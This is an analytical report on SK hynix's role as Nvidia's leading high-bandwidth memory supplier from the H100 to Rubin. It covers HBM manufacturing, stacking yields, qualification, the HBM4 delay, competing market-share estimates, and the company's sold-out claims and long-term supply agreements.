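# SK hynix as Nvidia's main supplier of high-bandwidth memory, and the limits on AI accelerator output

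## How memory, processors and packaging become an AI accelerator

SK hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, has supplied most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Nvidia's AI accelerators since the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022. An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. HBM is made of memory chips stacked vertically and placed beside that processor, so data moves between them very fast. The other two big makers of HBM are Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

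Analysts and journalists often say that SK hynix is Nvidia's sole or lead supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that its HBM is sold out, and that HBM and a packaging method called CoWoS jointly limit how many accelerators the industry can build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, also runs the CoWoS lines. All three claims depend on how manufacturers assemble an accelerator and why a buyer short of memory cannot simply order it from another supplier.

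### Why an accelerator needs HBM

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and answers a prompt in two phases. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains why the phases strain different parts of the hardware. During prefill, the processor works through the whole prompt at once, and is usually limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, it must fetch the weights from memory again, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far. It does little arithmetic on each byte it fetches, so it spends much of its time waiting for data.

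For a single user, the shortest possible time per token is roughly

(W + K) / B

where W is the size of the weights, K the size of the KV cache and B the memory bandwidth. A model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each occupies 16 GB. An H100, at its peak of 3.35 terabytes a second (TB/s), takes about 4.8 milliseconds to read that much, which caps the output at around 210 tokens a second even before the KV cache comes in. Faster arithmetic would not raise the cap.

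Real systems can fall well short of it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models of about this size, for one user at a time, on four Nvidia processors. The slowest, the L4, reached 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the H100 reached only 27%. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth, but those figures imply it ran less than four times as fast. Specified bandwidth is therefore an unreliable guide to speed, though data centres don't mainly run small models for one user at a time. For large models serving many people, *BOOST* (2026), a paper on memory access during inference, still treats decode as limited by bandwidth, and also by capacity when the operator wants to maximise total output.

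Capacity matters because the weights have to fit somewhere. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, has 670 GB of them, and each user with a context of 32,000 tokens adds another gigabyte of KV cache. Nine H100s, at 80 GB each, can just hold the weights and about 50 such users. Three of Nvidia's newest accelerators, from the Rubin generation, can hold the weights and more than 190 users. (Both sums ignore the other things that take up memory.)

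HBM gets its high bandwidth from its large number of data pins. A DDR5 module, the ordinary memory in a server, moves 51 gigabytes a second when each data pin carries 6.4 gigabits a second. An HBM3 stack at the same pin speed moves 819 gigabytes a second, because it has 1,024 data pins and the module has 64. Ma and Patterson write that two chip start-ups, Cerebras and Groq, tried to do without HBM by filling their processors with fast on-chip memory, but language models became too large for it and both companies had to add external DRAM.

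### From wafer to server

TSMC makes the processor die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres and holds 80 billion transistors, according to Nvidia (2022). Processing a wafer this advanced generally takes three months or more. Epoch AI, a research group that models the supply of AI chips, estimates that TSMC then needs one to four weeks to test the wafer and cut it into dies.

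The memory maker has to start earlier. It begins with DRAM dies, single memory chips still joined together on their wafer. Hsu (2025) describes the process in *Advancements in HBM Process Technology*. The maker etches thousands of tiny holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to form vertical connections, or through-silicon vias (TSVs). It lays down the wiring, fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds the back until the wafer is very thin and adds solder bumps. Then it stacks the dies on a base die, the chip that connects the memory to the processor, and seals the gaps. An 8-high stack has eight DRAM dies and a 12-high stack has twelve. SK hynix tests each finished stack before it goes any further, according to ServeTheHome's conference report, *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). In 2024 the market research firm TrendForce estimated that the whole cycle takes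 more than six months from wafer start to final packaging, one and a half to two months longer than for DDR5, according to TweakTown.

TSMC combines the processor dies and HBM stacks using a process called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). It mounts them side by side on an interposer, a layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry, and attaches the assembly to a substrate. Epoch AI allows about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing. Packaging can't begin until the HBM arrives, so a missing stack delays a finished processor. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, HBM can be connected to the processor only through advanced packaging of this kind.

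Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then mount the packages on boards and build the boards into servers, or into racks of 72 accelerators. These estimates add up to about eight months from when a memory maker starts its wafers to when the accelerator that uses them is ready to ship. Nvidia therefore has to commit to buying memory long before it knows exactly how many accelerators it will sell.

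### Why HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM

HBM uses more silicon per bit than ordinary DRAM, partly because the vertical connections take up room on every die. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* found that SK hynix's DDR4 stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while its HBM3 stores 0.16. TrendForce reports a smaller difference between HBM and DDR5, with an HBM die 35 to 45% larger at the same capacity and on the same manufacturing process.

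HBM's yield, the share of manufactured parts that work, is also lower. TrendForce put it 20 to 30% below DDR5's in 2024. A die 40% larger with three-quarters of the yield needs nearly twice the wafer area for each working bit. I-Connect007's *HBM3e Production Surge* (2024) reported another TrendForce estimate from that year, with yields of 50 to 60% and 60% more wafer area than other DRAM. Manufacturers rarely publish yields, so these are outside estimates. By either estimate, a factory that switches from ordinary DRAM to HBM makes far fewer bits. It also needs TSV equipment, which SemiAnalysis calls the main bottleneck in converting a line.

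Bonding losses compound as more dies are stacked. If each die is bonded correctly 99% of the time and one bad joint ruins the stack, 92% of 8-high stacks survive (0.99 to the eighth power), along with 89% of 12-high stacks and 85% of 16-high ones. At 97% per die, the survival rates fall to 78%, 69% and 61%. Each failed stack also wastes good dies along with the bad one. These rates are illustrative, but the compounding explains why a small lead in bonding is worth so much to a memory maker.

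Adding layers to a stack is also difficult because its maximum height is fixed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Jaesik Lee, a packaging executive at SK hynix, explained that an HBM4 stack can be at most 775 microns tall, the thickness of the processor wafer, because a taller stack would rise above the processor beside it and obstruct the cooling plate. Each extra layer therefore requires thinner dies and narrower gaps. When SK hynix went from 8-high to 12-high HBM3, its dies became 40% thinner, and its engineers recalled that the existing packaging process could no longer keep them under control.

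Memory makers bond the stacked dies in different ways. SK hynix uses mass reflow-molded underfill (MR-MUF). It stacks the dies, melts all the solder joints at the same time and fills the gaps with a liquid that hardens. For taller stacks, it also presses each die lightly into place during stacking. Samsung and Micron lay a film between the dies and bond every layer with heat and pressure, which Hsu says takes longer and puts more stress on the chips. Hsu credits MR-MUF with keeping SK hynix ahead in yield and performance.

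If a memory stack fails after CoWoS packaging, the processor and the other stacks in the package may be wasted too. Customers therefore test and approve a supplier's part before buying it in volume, a process called qualification that can take many months. SK hynix sent out its first samples of 12-high HBM4 in March 2025, and later that year TrendForce relayed a Korean newspaper's report that the memory was in the final stage of quality testing for Nvidia's next accelerators. A supplier has to repeat the process for a taller stack. In August 2026, SK hynix was mass-producing 12-high HBM4 while customers were still qualifying the 16-high version.

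A new supplier needs more than a factory, and its usable supply can fall far short of its announced capacity. In 2024 Samsung planned to raise its TSV capacity from 120,000 wafers a month to 170,000 within a year, but DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory research service, cautioned that such expansions depended on the products passing customers' tests. It added that in earlier generations makers had needed at least two quarters of practice to reach stable yields.

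### The memory in Nvidia's accelerators

Nvidia's accelerators since 2022 belong to three generations: Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (the B200 and B300) and Rubin.

| Accelerator | HBM generation | Stacks | Stack height | Capacity | Peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM5) | HBM3 | 5 | 8-high | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | HBM3E | 6 | 8-high | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | HBM3E | 8 | 8-high | 192 GB | about 8 TB/s |
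| B300 | HBM3E | 8 | 12-high | 288 GB | about 8 TB/s |
| Rubin | HBM4 | 8 | 12-high | 288 GB | up to 22 TB/s |

Some of the table's figures come from sources other than Nvidia's specifications. Nvidia gives the H100's capacity and number of stacks, and Rubin's capacity, stack height and bandwidth. It puts Rubin's bandwidth at 2.8 times Blackwell's, and the Blackwell bandwidths are calculated from that ratio. The stack counts for Blackwell and Rubin come from Ma and Patterson and from Hsu. Yole Group, which takes chips apart to study them, found eight DRAM dies and 16 GB in an HBM3 stack from Nvidia's GH200, a Hopper product, and five such stacks make the H100's 80 GB. For the B200, the table uses the 192 GB that TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* gives for the GB200, which has the same processor.

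Multiplying the number of stacks by the dies per stack and the capacity of each die gives a check on the other memory capacities. An HBM3E die usually holds 3 GB, so the B300's 96 dies hold 288 GB and the H200's 48 hold 144 GB. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, also lists 144 GB for the H200, but Nvidia advertises 141 GB.

Nvidia made the H200 by upgrading the H100's memory and keeping the same processor. The processor has room for six memory stacks, but the H100 uses only five. The H200 uses all six and switches to HBM3E, which together give it about 75% more memory.

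The number of DRAM dies per accelerator has risen from 40 in the H100 to 96 in the B300 and Rubin, so Nvidia would need well over twice as many working DRAM dies even if it sold the same number of accelerators.

### What changed with HBM4

HBM4 doubles the data pins on each stack from 1,024 to 2,048 and changes the base die. SK hynix made its own base dies up to HBM3E, as KED Global's *SK Hynix, TSMC tie up to stay ahead of Samsung* reported in 2024. For HBM4 it turned to TSMC, whose processes for logic chips (chips that compute, such as processors) could fit more functions into the same small area. Hsu lists the SK hynix base die as a 12-nanometre TSMC part. Samsung makes its own on a more advanced 4-nanometre process, and Samsung (2026) presents cooperation between its memory and foundry (contract chipmaking) businesses as an advantage in quality and yield. Micron stayed with an in-house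 base die for HBM4 and did not yet move to a foundry's logic process.

TrendForce (2025) expected HBM4 to carry a price premium of over 30%, compared with about 20% for HBM3E at its launch. It attributed this to larger dies and the logic base die.

Nvidia has also asked for more speed than the HBM4 standard requires. Rubin's memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s, spread over eight stacks, requires about 10.7 gigabits a second per pin. That is a third more than the standard's 8, so a supplier could exceed the standard and still be too slow for the fastest Rubin. An earlier outline of Rubin had only 13 TB/s, which eight stacks could deliver at 6.4 gigabits a second per pin. Samsung advertises 11.7 for its HBM4, and SK hynix advertises more than 10.

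TSMC, which makes and packages Nvidia's processors, now also makes the base die in SK hynix's memory, so trouble at TSMC could hold up an accelerator at three points. The next generation of memory, HBM4E, seems likely to tie memory makers more closely to TSMC, because customers can order custom base dies that take over some of the processor's work. Hsiao (2026), in *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies*, wrote in September that Micron had confirmed TSMC as the maker of its next base die, while SK hynix was reportedly considering Intel alongside TSMC. A month later, even Samsung, which has its own foundry, was reported to have agreed to Nvidia's request to have TSMC make the base dies for its custom HBM4E (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies*).

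## Sole, lead or largest supplier: SK hynix's position from the H100 to Rubin

People who call SK hynix Nvidia's main HBM supplier may mean any of four things: it is the only maker Nvidia has approved for a product, it sells Nvidia more HBM than anyone else does, it sells the most HBM to all customers combined, or it was first to ship a new generation. All four were true at the same time only for the H100. They can differ because a company can ship first and still end up with a small share, or lead the whole market while a rival sells more to Nvidia.

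| Claim about SK hynix | H100 (HBM3) | H200 and Blackwell (HBM3E) | Rubin (HBM4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved supplier | Yes | No, Micron joined with the H200 | No, Nvidia cleared all three makers |
| Largest supplier to Nvidia | Yes | Very probably | Probably by planned volume, uncertain for 2026 deliveries |
| Largest HBM seller overall | Yes | Yes | Yes up to mid-2026, disputed since |
| First to ship | Yes | Disputed with Micron | No, Samsung was first |

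### The H100 and the end of exclusivity

In June 2022 SK hynix (2022) announced that it had begun mass-producing HBM3 for the H100, seven months after announcing that it had developed the memory. According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, Nvidia had just finished evaluating the samples and expected to ship systems from the third quarter.

In 2023 SK hynix was still the only company mass-producing HBM3, according to TrendForce research reported in TechPowerUp's *HBM Supply Leader SK Hynix's Market Share to Exceed 50% in 2023*. TrendForce put the 2022 HBM market at 50% for SK hynix, 40% for Samsung and 10% for Micron, and expected SK hynix to reach 53% in 2023. Samsung's 40% must have come from older HBM generations. SK hynix was therefore the only HBM supplier for the H100, though it held only about half of the overall HBM market.

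Micron ended that exclusivity. On 26 February 2024 Micron (2024) announced volume production of HBM3E and said that its 8-high, 24 GB stack would be part of the H200, which was due to ship in the second quarter. TrendForce's *[News] Micron Begins Mass Production of HBM3e for NVIDIA's H200* (2024) described this as the end of SK hynix's run as sole supplier for the H100, although Micron was supplying newer memory for a different product. SK hynix was the sole supplier of the H100's HBM3 from 2022, but it was no longer the sole supplier for Nvidia's accelerators as a whole once the H200 arrived in 2024.

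Micron can also claim to have been first with HBM3E. On 19 March 2024, three weeks after Micron's announcement, SK hynix declared itself the first company to mass-produce it, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #SK Hynix*. Each company decides for itself when mass production has begun, so the press releases don't establish which was first. The sampling dates slightly favour Micron. According to TrendForce's timeline, Micron gave Nvidia its 8-high samples at the end of July 2023, SK hynix followed in mid-August, and Samsung in early October.

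That late start helps explain why Samsung's HBM3E qualified late, since Nvidia could not begin testing it until about two months after receiving Micron's. But Samsung still had only 15% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. A two-month gap in 2023 would not normally leave a company that far behind almost two years later, so the testing itself, or changes Samsung had to make to the product, presumably took longer too.

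### Blackwell: a lead without exclusivity

The B200's HBM3E stacks hold 24 GB each, the same capacity as the stack Micron announced for the H200, so SK hynix was not the only company making suitable memory. But neither company publishes how Nvidia divided its orders.

Indirect evidence points to a clear SK hynix lead. In September 2025, TrendForce expected SK hynix to remain Nvidia's dominant supplier in 2026, citing the partnerships of 2024 and 2025, its mature and reliable technology, and its large capacity (I-Connect007, *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition*). Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, attributes the company's commanding position in HBM to its sales of HBM3 and HBM3E to Nvidia.

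Blackwell also stayed important for longer than Nvidia had planned. TrendForce (2026) reported in January that Nvidia had raised its shipment targets for the B300, ordered more HBM3E and revised Rubin's production schedule. HBM3E still brought in most of the industry's HBM revenue in the second quarter, according to Jie. SK hynix could therefore keep selling Nvidia large amounts of memory even when its HBM4 had problems.

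### Rubin and the HBM4 delay

SK hynix says it was first to develop HBM4, but Samsung was first to ship it. Samsung took a risk by making its DRAM dies on a new process, 1c, while its competitors' first HBM4 used the older 1b process, which they already knew from HBM3E. A finer process like 1c can store more data in the same area and use less power, but a manufacturer needs time to raise its yield. In January TrendForce thought Samsung was most likely to qualify first and might gain an advantage in the fastest Rubin products. It still expected SK hynix to supply most HBM bits in 2026, because SK hynix had already secured its contracts.

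Samsung began commercial shipments of HBM4 in February 2026. In the middle of that month, all three makers were still in the final stages of validation, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26* (2026), and TrendForce later dated Samsung's first shipments to the second quarter. The dates probably differ because Samsung counts from its first commercial deliveries and TrendForce from the end of validation, but Samsung was ahead on either date.

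Reports of a delay at SK hynix began in the spring. DIGITIMES wrote that the company had moved the start of mass production from the end of the second quarter to the third because Nvidia had changed its plans for Rubin. Digital Today reported that SK hynix denied this on an earnings call, saying it was following the timetable agreed with customers and already producing the volumes they had asked for.

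On 23 June, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that SK hynix had trouble synchronising the HBM4 interface, the part that sends and receives data signals, and that this had pushed mass production into the third quarter. TrendForce significantly cut its forecast of SK hynix's HBM4 shipments for the year and raised Samsung's. It lowered Micron's only slightly, because Micron was still using most of its HBM capacity for HBM3E.

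Weeks earlier, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were all cleared to supply HBM4 for Vera Rubin, the platform that combines Rubin accelerators with Nvidia's Vera processors. The Next Web's *Nvidia locks in SK Hynix for the AI memory race* reported this as the first confirmation for all three. TrendForce had suggested in 2025 that Nvidia might allow extra time for a second phase of certification after a supplier's initial approval, or assign suppliers different tiers of the product. Either arrangement would reconcile Huang's announcement with the delay, but Nvidia has not said whether it used either.

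SK hynix began volume shipments of 12-high HBM4 to Nvidia at the end of June, according to a Korean report relayed by Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*. The company also says its first volume shipments were in the second quarter. But it told investors in July that some high-value products had slipped into the second half of the year, and 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*, took these to include HBM4. SK hynix seems to have met its second-quarter date only days before the quarter ended, with most of the volume still to come.

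This makes the most common estimate of its Rubin share hard to use. In early June, The Next Web cited analysts who gave SK hynix 60 to 70% of the HBM4 allocated to Vera Rubin, Samsung 25 to 30% and Micron the rest. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that Nvidia now ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. If each rack has 72 accelerators with eight stacks apiece, 1,000 racks a month need 576,000 stacks, and a 60 to 70% share would require SK hynix to supply about 346,000 to 403,000 of them.

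However, the analysts were estimating how Nvidia had allocated its orders, which may differ from what each supplier delivers. Their figures also came out before TrendForce cut its forecast for SK hynix. Samsung had by then been shipping HBM4 commercially for about four months, and in August Nvidia was reportedly asking both Korean makers for more 8-high stacks. SK hynix could still deliver the most HBM4 for Rubin over the platform's life. For 2026 alone, a share of 60 to 70% looks too high unless the company accounted for a much larger share of deliveries in the second half.

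The delay also freed DRAM capacity, which SK hynix used for DDR5 and for LPDDR5, a low-power memory. The delay probably cost the company less than the lost HBM4 sales would suggest, because HBM makers agree prices and volumes with customers in advance, while the price of ordinary DRAM was rising quickly. TrendForce noted that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, had said in March that Micron earned higher margins on its other memory than on HBM. According to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 2분기 영업이익 60.5조원 사상 최대…컨센은 하회*, SK hynix's second-quarter revenue was 3.9% below analysts' forecasts, and some observers blamed its concentration on HBM, which they thought had limited its gains from the shortage of ordinary DRAM.

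### What the market-share figures measure

SK hynix's lead in the HBM market as a whole has narrowed since 2025, but the estimates don't all measure the same thing. Counterpoint and IDC, another research firm, estimate each maker's share of HBM revenue. IDC's figure appears in SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its US share offering. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, cites the financial firms Bernstein and UBS. Bernstein estimates sales in dollars, while UBS forecasts bit share, the proportion of total memory capacity shipped.

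| Estimate | Period | Measure | SK hynix | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | Q2 2025 | Revenue share | 64% | 15% |
| Counterpoint | Q1 2026 | Revenue share | 58% | 21% |
| IDC | Q1 2026 | Revenue share | 56.4% | not given |
| Counterpoint | Q2 2026 | Revenue share | 50% | 33% |
| Bernstein | Q3 2026 | Sales, inferred from exports | $7.6 billion | $8.7 billion |
| UBS | 2027 (forecast) | Bit share | 39% | 41% |

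Counterpoint's and IDC's estimates for the first quarter of 2026 are close, which makes both somewhat more credible. Samsung's share then rose 12 percentage points in one quarter as its HBM4 shipments grew. Samsung expected further gains, with HBM4 bringing in over 60% of its HBM revenue in the second half of the year.

Bernstein's estimate would put Samsung ahead of SK hynix for the first time in the current HBM boom. It relies on Korean export statistics, which record HBM by region. Bernstein credited Samsung with exports from South Chungcheong, where it packages its HBM, and SK hynix with exports from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. The method is sensitive to timing because exports from SK hynix's regions nearly doubled between August and September, so a shift of a few weeks could move a large amount of revenue from one quarter to the next.

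The change of source also explains much of the apparent change of leader. Both sources show Samsung catching up fast, but they disagree about how far ahead SK hynix was in the second quarter. Bernstein's figures show HBM sales growing 33% at Samsung and 11% at SK hynix from the second quarter to the third. Working backwards gives second-quarter sales of about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK hynix, a lead of only 5%. Counterpoint's figures for the same quarter show SK hynix selling 50% more than Samsung. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares would leave SK hynix about 25% ahead in the third quarter.

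Bernstein also found that Samsung's September exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK hynix's, and took this as a sign that Samsung's HBM4 had become more competitive. The ratio depends on the mix of products as well as their prices, so it is not a direct comparison of HBM prices.

None of these figures measures what Nvidia buys. Counterpoint, IDC and UBS count HBM sold to every customer, including Nvidia's competitors, so Samsung could gain share without selling more HBM to Nvidia. A maker's revenue share also rises when it sells more of an expensive generation, while bit share treats a gigabyte of HBM3E and a gigabyte of HBM4 the same. Export statistics show the region a shipment left and the country it went to, but not whose accelerator will use it. For example, more than a fifth of September's HBM exports went to Malaysia, and Bernstein thinks much of that came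 from SK hynix. A direct measure would require Nvidia's purchases broken down by supplier and generation.

On its October earnings call, shortly after Bernstein's estimate came out, SK hynix said that HBM4 yields had beaten its plan, that it had raised its target, and that its yields in both chipmaking and packaging were among the best in the industry, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. It also said it was shipping 12-high HBM4 on the schedule agreed with its main customer and expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both volume and revenue in the fourth quarter, which would mean the worst of the delay is over. But the company gave no percentages, and a good yield does not show which maker sold more in the third quarter.

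### Who depends on whom

SK hynix depends on Nvidia much less than it did a year ago. Its half-year report does not name its largest customers, but *SK hynix's No. 2 customer closes in on Nvidia in 1H26 sales* (Wang, 2026) identifies the largest as Nvidia. Sales to that customer rose 62%, from 10.9 trillion won in the first half of 2025 to 17.6 trillion in the first half of 2026. But the customer's share of SK hynix's revenue fell from 27.3% to 13.4% because total revenue more than tripled, according to *SK하이닉스, 상반기 美 매출 84.6조…엔비디아 추정 고객 17.6조* (권, 2026).

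A second customer bought almost as much, 17.2 trillion won or 13.0% of revenue. People in the industry think it is a large technology company such as Microsoft or Google. It may already have overtaken Nvidia. According to the prospectus, SK hynix's two largest customers accounted for 14.8% and 12.4% of first-quarter revenue. If Nvidia was the largest and this customer the second largest, as they were over the half-year, then Nvidia spent about 9.8 trillion won in the second quarter and the second customer about 10.7 trillion. These totals cover all SK hynix products, including ordinary DRAM and flash storage, so they don't show which customer buys more HBM.

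HBM itself has become a smaller part of the business. Bernstein's $7.6 billion for the third quarter comes to 10.05 trillion won, and SK hynix reported total revenue of 104.62 trillion:

10.05 / 104.62 ≈ 9.6%

If Bernstein has underestimated SK hynix's HBM sales, the share would be higher, but probably not by much. Carrying Counterpoint's second-quarter ratio forward, as above, and keeping Bernstein's figure for Samsung would put those sales at about $11 billion, or 14% of the company's revenue.

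HBM's share of revenue was far larger in 2025. Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You* estimates that HBM brought in around 40% of the company's DRAM revenue that year, though it made up only 8% of the bits. DRAM was 77% of total revenue, so HBM's share of the total was about 31%, or roughly 7.5 trillion won a quarter. HBM sales have therefore grown since then, even on Bernstein's low figure, but revenue from other memory has grown much faster.

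Samsung depends on Nvidia even less. Nvidia was not among its five largest customers in the first half of 2026, according to Wang (2026), *SK hynix adds second major customer as Nvidia misses Samsung's top five*. Samsung sells a much wider range of products, so Nvidia can be an important buyer of its HBM without being one of its largest customers overall.

The main risk for Nvidia in depending on SK hynix is a shortage of memory, not its price. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter from August to October, according to *엔비디아 '루빈' 전환에 삼성·하닉 성장 기회…중국 규제는 변수* (권, 2026). Even if Nvidia had bought all the HBM that Bernstein thinks SK hynix sold in the third quarter, it would have spent about 7% of that revenue. Nvidia can absorb a higher price, though rising memory costs are already squeezing its profit margin. But it can't sell a Rubin accelerator that is missing one of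 its eight HBM stacks. Approving Samsung and Micron reduces that risk only if they have HBM4 to spare when SK hynix falls short.

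## Sold-out capacity, supply agreements and the Chey-Huang meetings

SK hynix can help Nvidia through a shortage only with memory it hasn't promised to other customers, and it says it has almost none left before 2030. "Sold out" can mean several things, some firmer than others. A memory maker may have signed contracts that run for several years, or it may have agreed only the coming year's HBM volumes and prices with its main customers, as is usual in the industry. It may also still be negotiating with customers who want more than it can make but can withdraw without penalty.

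### The 2024 statements

In February 2024 Kim Ki-tae, who runs SK hynix's HBM sales and marketing, said the company had already sold that year's HBM. On 2 May SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told a press conference in Icheon that its HBM was sold out for 2024 and almost sold out for 2025. The company did not publish the contracts, volumes or prices behind either statement.

HBM takes more than six months to make, so SK hynix had to start the wafers for its last 2024 deliveries by about June, and it is unlikely to have done so without orders. The claim about 2025 was less firm. TrendForce reported that same month that buyers and makers had begun negotiating 2025 prices only in the second quarter, so "almost sold out" probably meant that customers had asked for nearly all of the 2025 output but had not yet agreed on prices.

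### "Effectively sold out" through 2029

On its earnings call of 28 October 2026, SK hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" for the next three years, through 2029. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that the company based this on the volume in its signed long-term agreements (LTAs) plus the demand it was still discussing with customers. The company considers those talks very likely to end in orders because customers have brought specific purchasing plans.

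| Year | Signed LTAs | Yearly HBM volumes and prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Over 50% of total capacity | Agreed with main customers |
| 2028 | Over 50% of total capacity | None announced |
| 2029 | Share not given | None announced |

The long-term agreements usually run for five years, so many should still be in force in 2029, and SK hynix plans to keep about the same share of its capacity under such agreements. But the company has not said how much of its 2029 output customers have already signed for. The 50% figure is a share of SK hynix's total capacity, so the share of its 2028 HBM already sold could be much higher or much lower.

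SK hynix also said on the call that it would use the capacity outside the LTAs flexibly as market conditions change. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*, took this to mean that the company was leaving itself room to adjust supply as demand and prices move. It could not do that with output it had already committed. Up to half of its capacity is therefore "sold out" only in the sense that SK hynix expects no trouble finding buyers for it.

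It is unclear whether Nvidia has a long-term agreement (LTA) with SK hynix. SK hynix has signed 14 LTAs, up from the "more than ten" it mentioned in July. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, describes all 14 customers as major cloud providers, while 권 and 박 write only that the group includes such companies. If Nam is right, companies other than Nvidia have reserved over half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Some of them design their own accelerators and compete with Nvidia for HBM. Nvidia would then depend on the yearly negotiations, which SK hynix says it has finished for 2027. SK hynix did not name the customers, but it is unlikely to have settled its HBM sales for the year without Nvidia.

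### Price bands and deposits

Under SK hynix's long-term agreements (LTAs), the price follows the market within a range agreed with the customer. The customer also pays a deposit, which is meant to ensure that it places the orders it has planned. SK hynix has not disclosed the width of the ranges or the size of the deposits, though both determine how well the agreements would survive a fall in prices.

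Suppose memory sells for 100 today and a contract allows the price to move between 80 and 120. If the market rises to 150, the customer pays 120 and SK hynix gives up the difference. If it falls to 50, the customer pays 80, or 30 more than it would elsewhere. Assuming the customer would lose its deposit and owe nothing else, it saves money by walking away when

(F − P) × Q > D

where F is the lowest price in the contract, P the market price, Q the quantity still to be bought and D the deposit. In this example the deposit would have to be at least 37.5% of the value of the remaining purchases (30 divided by 80) to make leaving unprofitable. A customer might stay anyway for fear of getting no memory in the next shortage. That fear is strongest when memory is scarce, though, and the contract's lower limit matters only when it is plentiful.

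### Requests for twice the supply

SK hynix also said on the October call that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. It cited some customers' interest in shorter stacks as further evidence of the shortage.

The figure measures requests, which can exceed what customers would buy. A customer that needs 100 stacks and expects to receive half of what it asks for has a reason to ask for 200. It may also make the same request to Samsung and Micron, then cancel whatever it doesn't need. SK hynix didn't say whether it had corrected for this. Deposits would discourage inflated orders, but customers don't pay them until they sign an agreement.

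Even if all the requests are real, supply could catch up within a few years. The company expects the DRAM market to grow by about 25% in 2027, a rate limited by what makers can produce. At 25% a year, output takes just over three years to double. That fits SK hynix's forecast that the shortage will last through 2030, but only if demand keeps growing. With demand standing still, the gap would close around the end of 2029. (HBM output may also grow faster than DRAM as a whole.)

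At first, most of the new HBM will come from M15X, a plant in Cheongju where SK hynix is expanding HBM4 production. The company expects the plant to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. Nvidia's shipments should not reflect the full increase until the second half of 2027, because it takes about eight months to go from starting memory wafers to finishing an accelerator. The first factory at Yongin, a much larger site, is due to begin adding output in 2027, and SK hynix expects its capital spending that year to be well above this year's. It is also planning another Cheongju plant, M17.

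SK hynix is trying to expand without committing to all of that output. According to 권 and 박, it will put up the buildings at Yongin and M17 earlier than planned. It will then open their clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, in stages and install equipment as demand requires. An empty building shortens the wait when customers want more memory and costs far less than a fully equipped factory standing idle.

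### A lasting change or a later glut

Memory has always been a cyclical business because makers build factories when prices are high, and prices collapse when the factories open together. SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it made a profit of 83.3 trillion won, or 80% of revenue. Kwak told investors that long-term agreements were changing the structure of the business and opening a new phase of growth.

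He may well be right. Some customers have asked for agreements longer than five years, which suggests they don't expect memory to be cheap again soon. HBM also takes up much more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM, and finer manufacturing processes raise output less than they once did, so the same investment buys less supply than in earlier booms. HBM is also becoming harder to replace with a competitor's part. Ryu Young-ho, an analyst at NH Investment & Securities, told Reuters in June that memory was turning from a commodity into a more customer-specific business (Taipei Times, *Nvidia unveils S Korean deals*, 2026).

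High prices and the 80% margin could lead to a glut because they give Samsung, Micron and Chinese memory makers a strong reason to expand. SK hynix can slow only its own factories. Demand depends largely on a few cloud companies. SK hynix cited forecasts that their capital spending will rise by more than 60% in 2027 and that the market for AI data-centre infrastructure will grow by about 40% a year to 2030. But a glut could develop even if these companies' spending only stopped growing, because they would need roughly the same amount of new memory each year while makers kept adding capacity.

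After the Democrats won the US midterm elections, 권 (2026), in *젠슨 황 복귀설에 K반도체 촉각…HBM 협력은 "예정대로"*, expected closer scrutiny of data centres' power and water use, which could postpone server orders without cancelling them. Such a delay can still hurt a memory maker if its new factories open on time.

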